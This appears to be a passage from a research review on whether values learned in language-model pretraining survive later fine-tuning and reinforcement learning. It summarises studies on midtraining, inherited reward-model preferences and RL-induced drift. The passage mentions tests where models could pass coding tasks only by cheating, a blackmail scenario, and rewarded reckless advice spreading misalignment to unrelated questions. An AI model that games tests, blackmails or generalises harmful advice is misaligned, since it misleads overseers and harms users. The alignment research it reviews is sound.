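A value learned early is of little use to a developer if the next round of training removes it. *Alignment Pretraining* cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, which found that language models resist further training and tend to go back to what they learned in pretraining. This fits both earlier senses of "fixed", resistance and reversion. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that the same study found that extra fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. Premise 3 predicts this pattern, but it could be due to the size of pretraining as well as its position at the start.

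Minder and colleagues tested whether the values lasted by training their finished models on 60,000 further examples of chemistry teaching, which had nothing to do with those values. All the models became worse at following the constitution and more inclined to take the misaligned option, but those with early comments still did better than the others. Adding 3,000 of the old safety conversations to the chemistry examples restored most of what each model had lost. Constantinescu and colleagues had similarly found that a model keeps its first language if some of that language remains in its later training.

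Brazilek and Tidmarsh studied a single value, compassion for animals, because developers seldom train for it, which makes its effects easier to see. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 invented reports and policy documents in which organisations that considered animal welfare got better results. The documents never told the model that it ought to care about animals. On a test of 26 questions, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained instead on compassionate answers to users' questions.

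The comparison is weak evidence about which kind of text is better, because the first model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples of ordinary instructions and answers, so coming before the ordinary fine-tuning did not protect the value. But a few thousand documents at the end of pretraining are a tiny addition to the trillions of tokens a model like this has already been trained on, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that values from the bulk of pretraining last.

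*Helpfulness Hurts* used a similar model, and reports these scores on the English questions of an updated version of the compassion test.

| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on general helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Fine-tuning on programming | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on general helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 30.3% |

The small rise after fine-tuning on programming could be chance, but the fall after fine-tuning on helpfulness could not. The two kinds of fine-tuning also led to different answers to questions in other languages, though all the later training was in English. One question came from a farmer considering culling several hundred wild horses. The model fine-tuned on helpfulness recommended culling and fencing, and gave a price per head. The model fine-tuned on programming also put culling first, but mentioned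 the difficulty of killing the animals humanely and suggested fertility control or rehoming.

The example also shows a weakness of the test, which rewards a model for bringing up the animals' interests. A model that has learned to give short, practical answers will lose points even if it would weigh those interests when asked to choose. Some of the damage may not concern values, because the helpful model's answers seem to have become worse in general. It scored 22% on control questions, compared with 56% before the extra training and 78% for the programming model. The helpfulness examples were of uneven quality, with typos and factual mistakes.

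Training on programming left compassion intact when developers used fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, shown in the last row of the table, even programming halved the score after only 1,500 training examples. The reward for programming came from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, rather than from running the code to check whether it worked, and the helpfulness condition used a different reward model. A preference for a particular style of answer might therefore have displaced the discussion of animals. The results still make it unsafe to assume that a large amount of training on code will leave unrelated values unchanged.

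### Rewards that come with values

Developers usually build a reward model, which scores answers, by taking a pretrained language model and training it on pairs of answers that people have compared, until it can predict which answer people will prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored individual words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

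Reward models built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Llama did so for words about individual achievement and freedom. When one developer trained a reward model on each using the same preference data, the Gemma one scored "Love" highest and the Llama one "Freedom". The underlying Gemma and Llama models differed in the same way, even before any post-training. The difference was one of degree, since the Llama group's ten highest-scoring words also included more about relationships than about achievement.

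Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. But a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. Late training with a moderate amount of data can thus remove some inherited preferences but not others.

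The study doesn't show when in pretraining these preferences formed or which texts produced them, because Gemma and Llama differ in much more than their training data. Scoring a single word is also very different from choosing between honesty and kindness in a real case. The study matters for premise 3 because it suggests that rewards given late in training may not be independent of values formed earlier. If the judge model inherited its preferences from pretraining, then training another model to score well with it could strengthen a preference that both already had. Automatic checks of sums or code avoid this problem, but they can't score honesty or compassion.

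### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with automatic checks changed models less than fine-tuning did. They trained four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, either by fine-tuning or by rewarding correct answers. Before and after training, they measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept correction.

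| | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Scores that clearly shifted, out of 60 | 18 | 3 |

Fine-tuning raised 28 of the 60 scores and lowered 30, so it did not make the models uniformly worse. Reinforcement learning changed the scores less, partly because it penalized moving away from the original model. Adding a similar penalty to fine-tuning in two of the models cut the average change from 4.68 points to as little as 2.29. That is still more than under reinforcement learning, so the penalty probably isn't the whole explanation.

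These models had already been through post-training, so their good behaviour came partly from late training. The experiment shows that one kind of late training can leave the results of another in place, but not whether values from pretraining would survive reinforcement learning. Also, the models were rewarded for correct sums and code, which put no direct pressure on their values.

The comparison might also give a different result on harder tasks. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how far a model's written reasoning departs from ordinary language. They prove that this departure has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the final answer, because nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning close to human usage. Fine-tuning on fixed examples limits the departure because the model has to keep imitating those examples. In their experiments,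 reinforcement learning changed the language more than fine-tuning did when a task was new to the model and training could not simply bring out an existing ability. Values may behave differently from language, but Elcock and colleagues used familiar kinds of problem, so their finding may not extend to training that makes a model discover new methods.

Neither Minder and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues trained their models with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for what works. Minder's team used only fine-tuning. Tice's team added a stage in which the model learned from 270,000 fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Their results therefore show only that the effects of early text can survive a modest amount of late training.

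OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment that did include reinforcement learning. It used three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

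On Tice's own questions, the versions still ranked in the expected order after reinforcement learning, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. The differences shrank as the tests became less similar to the documents. In realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents about AIs mostly behaved alike, and at least as well as the version trained on neither set. On multi-step tasks, such as programming problems that the model could pass only by cheating, the versions' averages did not differ significantly.

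Surprisingly, training on documents about bad behaviour often helped as much as training on documents about good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made questions of alignment more prominent to the model, and that the particular choices in the stories mattered less. Tice's model that was trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than an ordinary one. If OpenAI's explanation is right, some of what looks like an early value in these experiments is knowledge about a topic, which later training can turn towards good or bad behaviour.

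Minder and colleagues cite OpenAI's experiment as evidence that reinforcement learning can erode alignment, but the results only partly support this. On the multiple-choice questions, scores stayed level or fell slightly in two of the versions. On the conversation tests, they rose during reinforcement learning in every case except a scenario about blackmail. The main decline was in the difference between the versions. OpenAI also added all its documents at the same point, after pretraining, and acknowledges that the effects might have lasted better if it had added them earlier. The experiment therefore shows how little influence text added once, after pretraining, can have on a model after reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether the same text would have had more influence if it had been included from the beginning. Minder and colleagues list as an open problem whether the values they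 instilled early would survive reinforcement learning.

OpenAI rewarded correct answers, which should not particularly favour one set of values over another. Rewarding certain conduct directly can have a much larger effect. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for risky advice about money, health and extreme sports to study how bad behaviour spreads. Without any safeguard, the rate of misaligned answers rose almost to the maximum, even on questions unrelated to the advice.

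Earlier training could limit the damage. In some versions, midtraining included documents that described unsafe behaviour as belonging to a special training context and the AI as well behaved elsewhere. With the broadest set of documents, the bad behaviour stayed within that context in every run. Narrower sets were less reliable. In related fine-tuning experiments, the method worked for a model with 120 billion parameters, but not consistently for one with 30 billion, and it had mixed success for one with 550 billion. Earlier training thus sometimes changed how far the effects of a later reward spread, but the researchers could not yet predict when it would.

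This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can override a model's usual behaviour when the reward opposes it, but weaker evidence that reward can create values the model did not get from pretraining. The internet text used in pretraining already includes many reckless advisers, and Marks and colleagues would expect the reward to move the assistant towards one of them.

Reward late in training can also improve a model's conduct broadly when it targets that conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. Pretraining presumably supplied kind and honest characters as well as reckless ones, so this result too could come from selecting among them.
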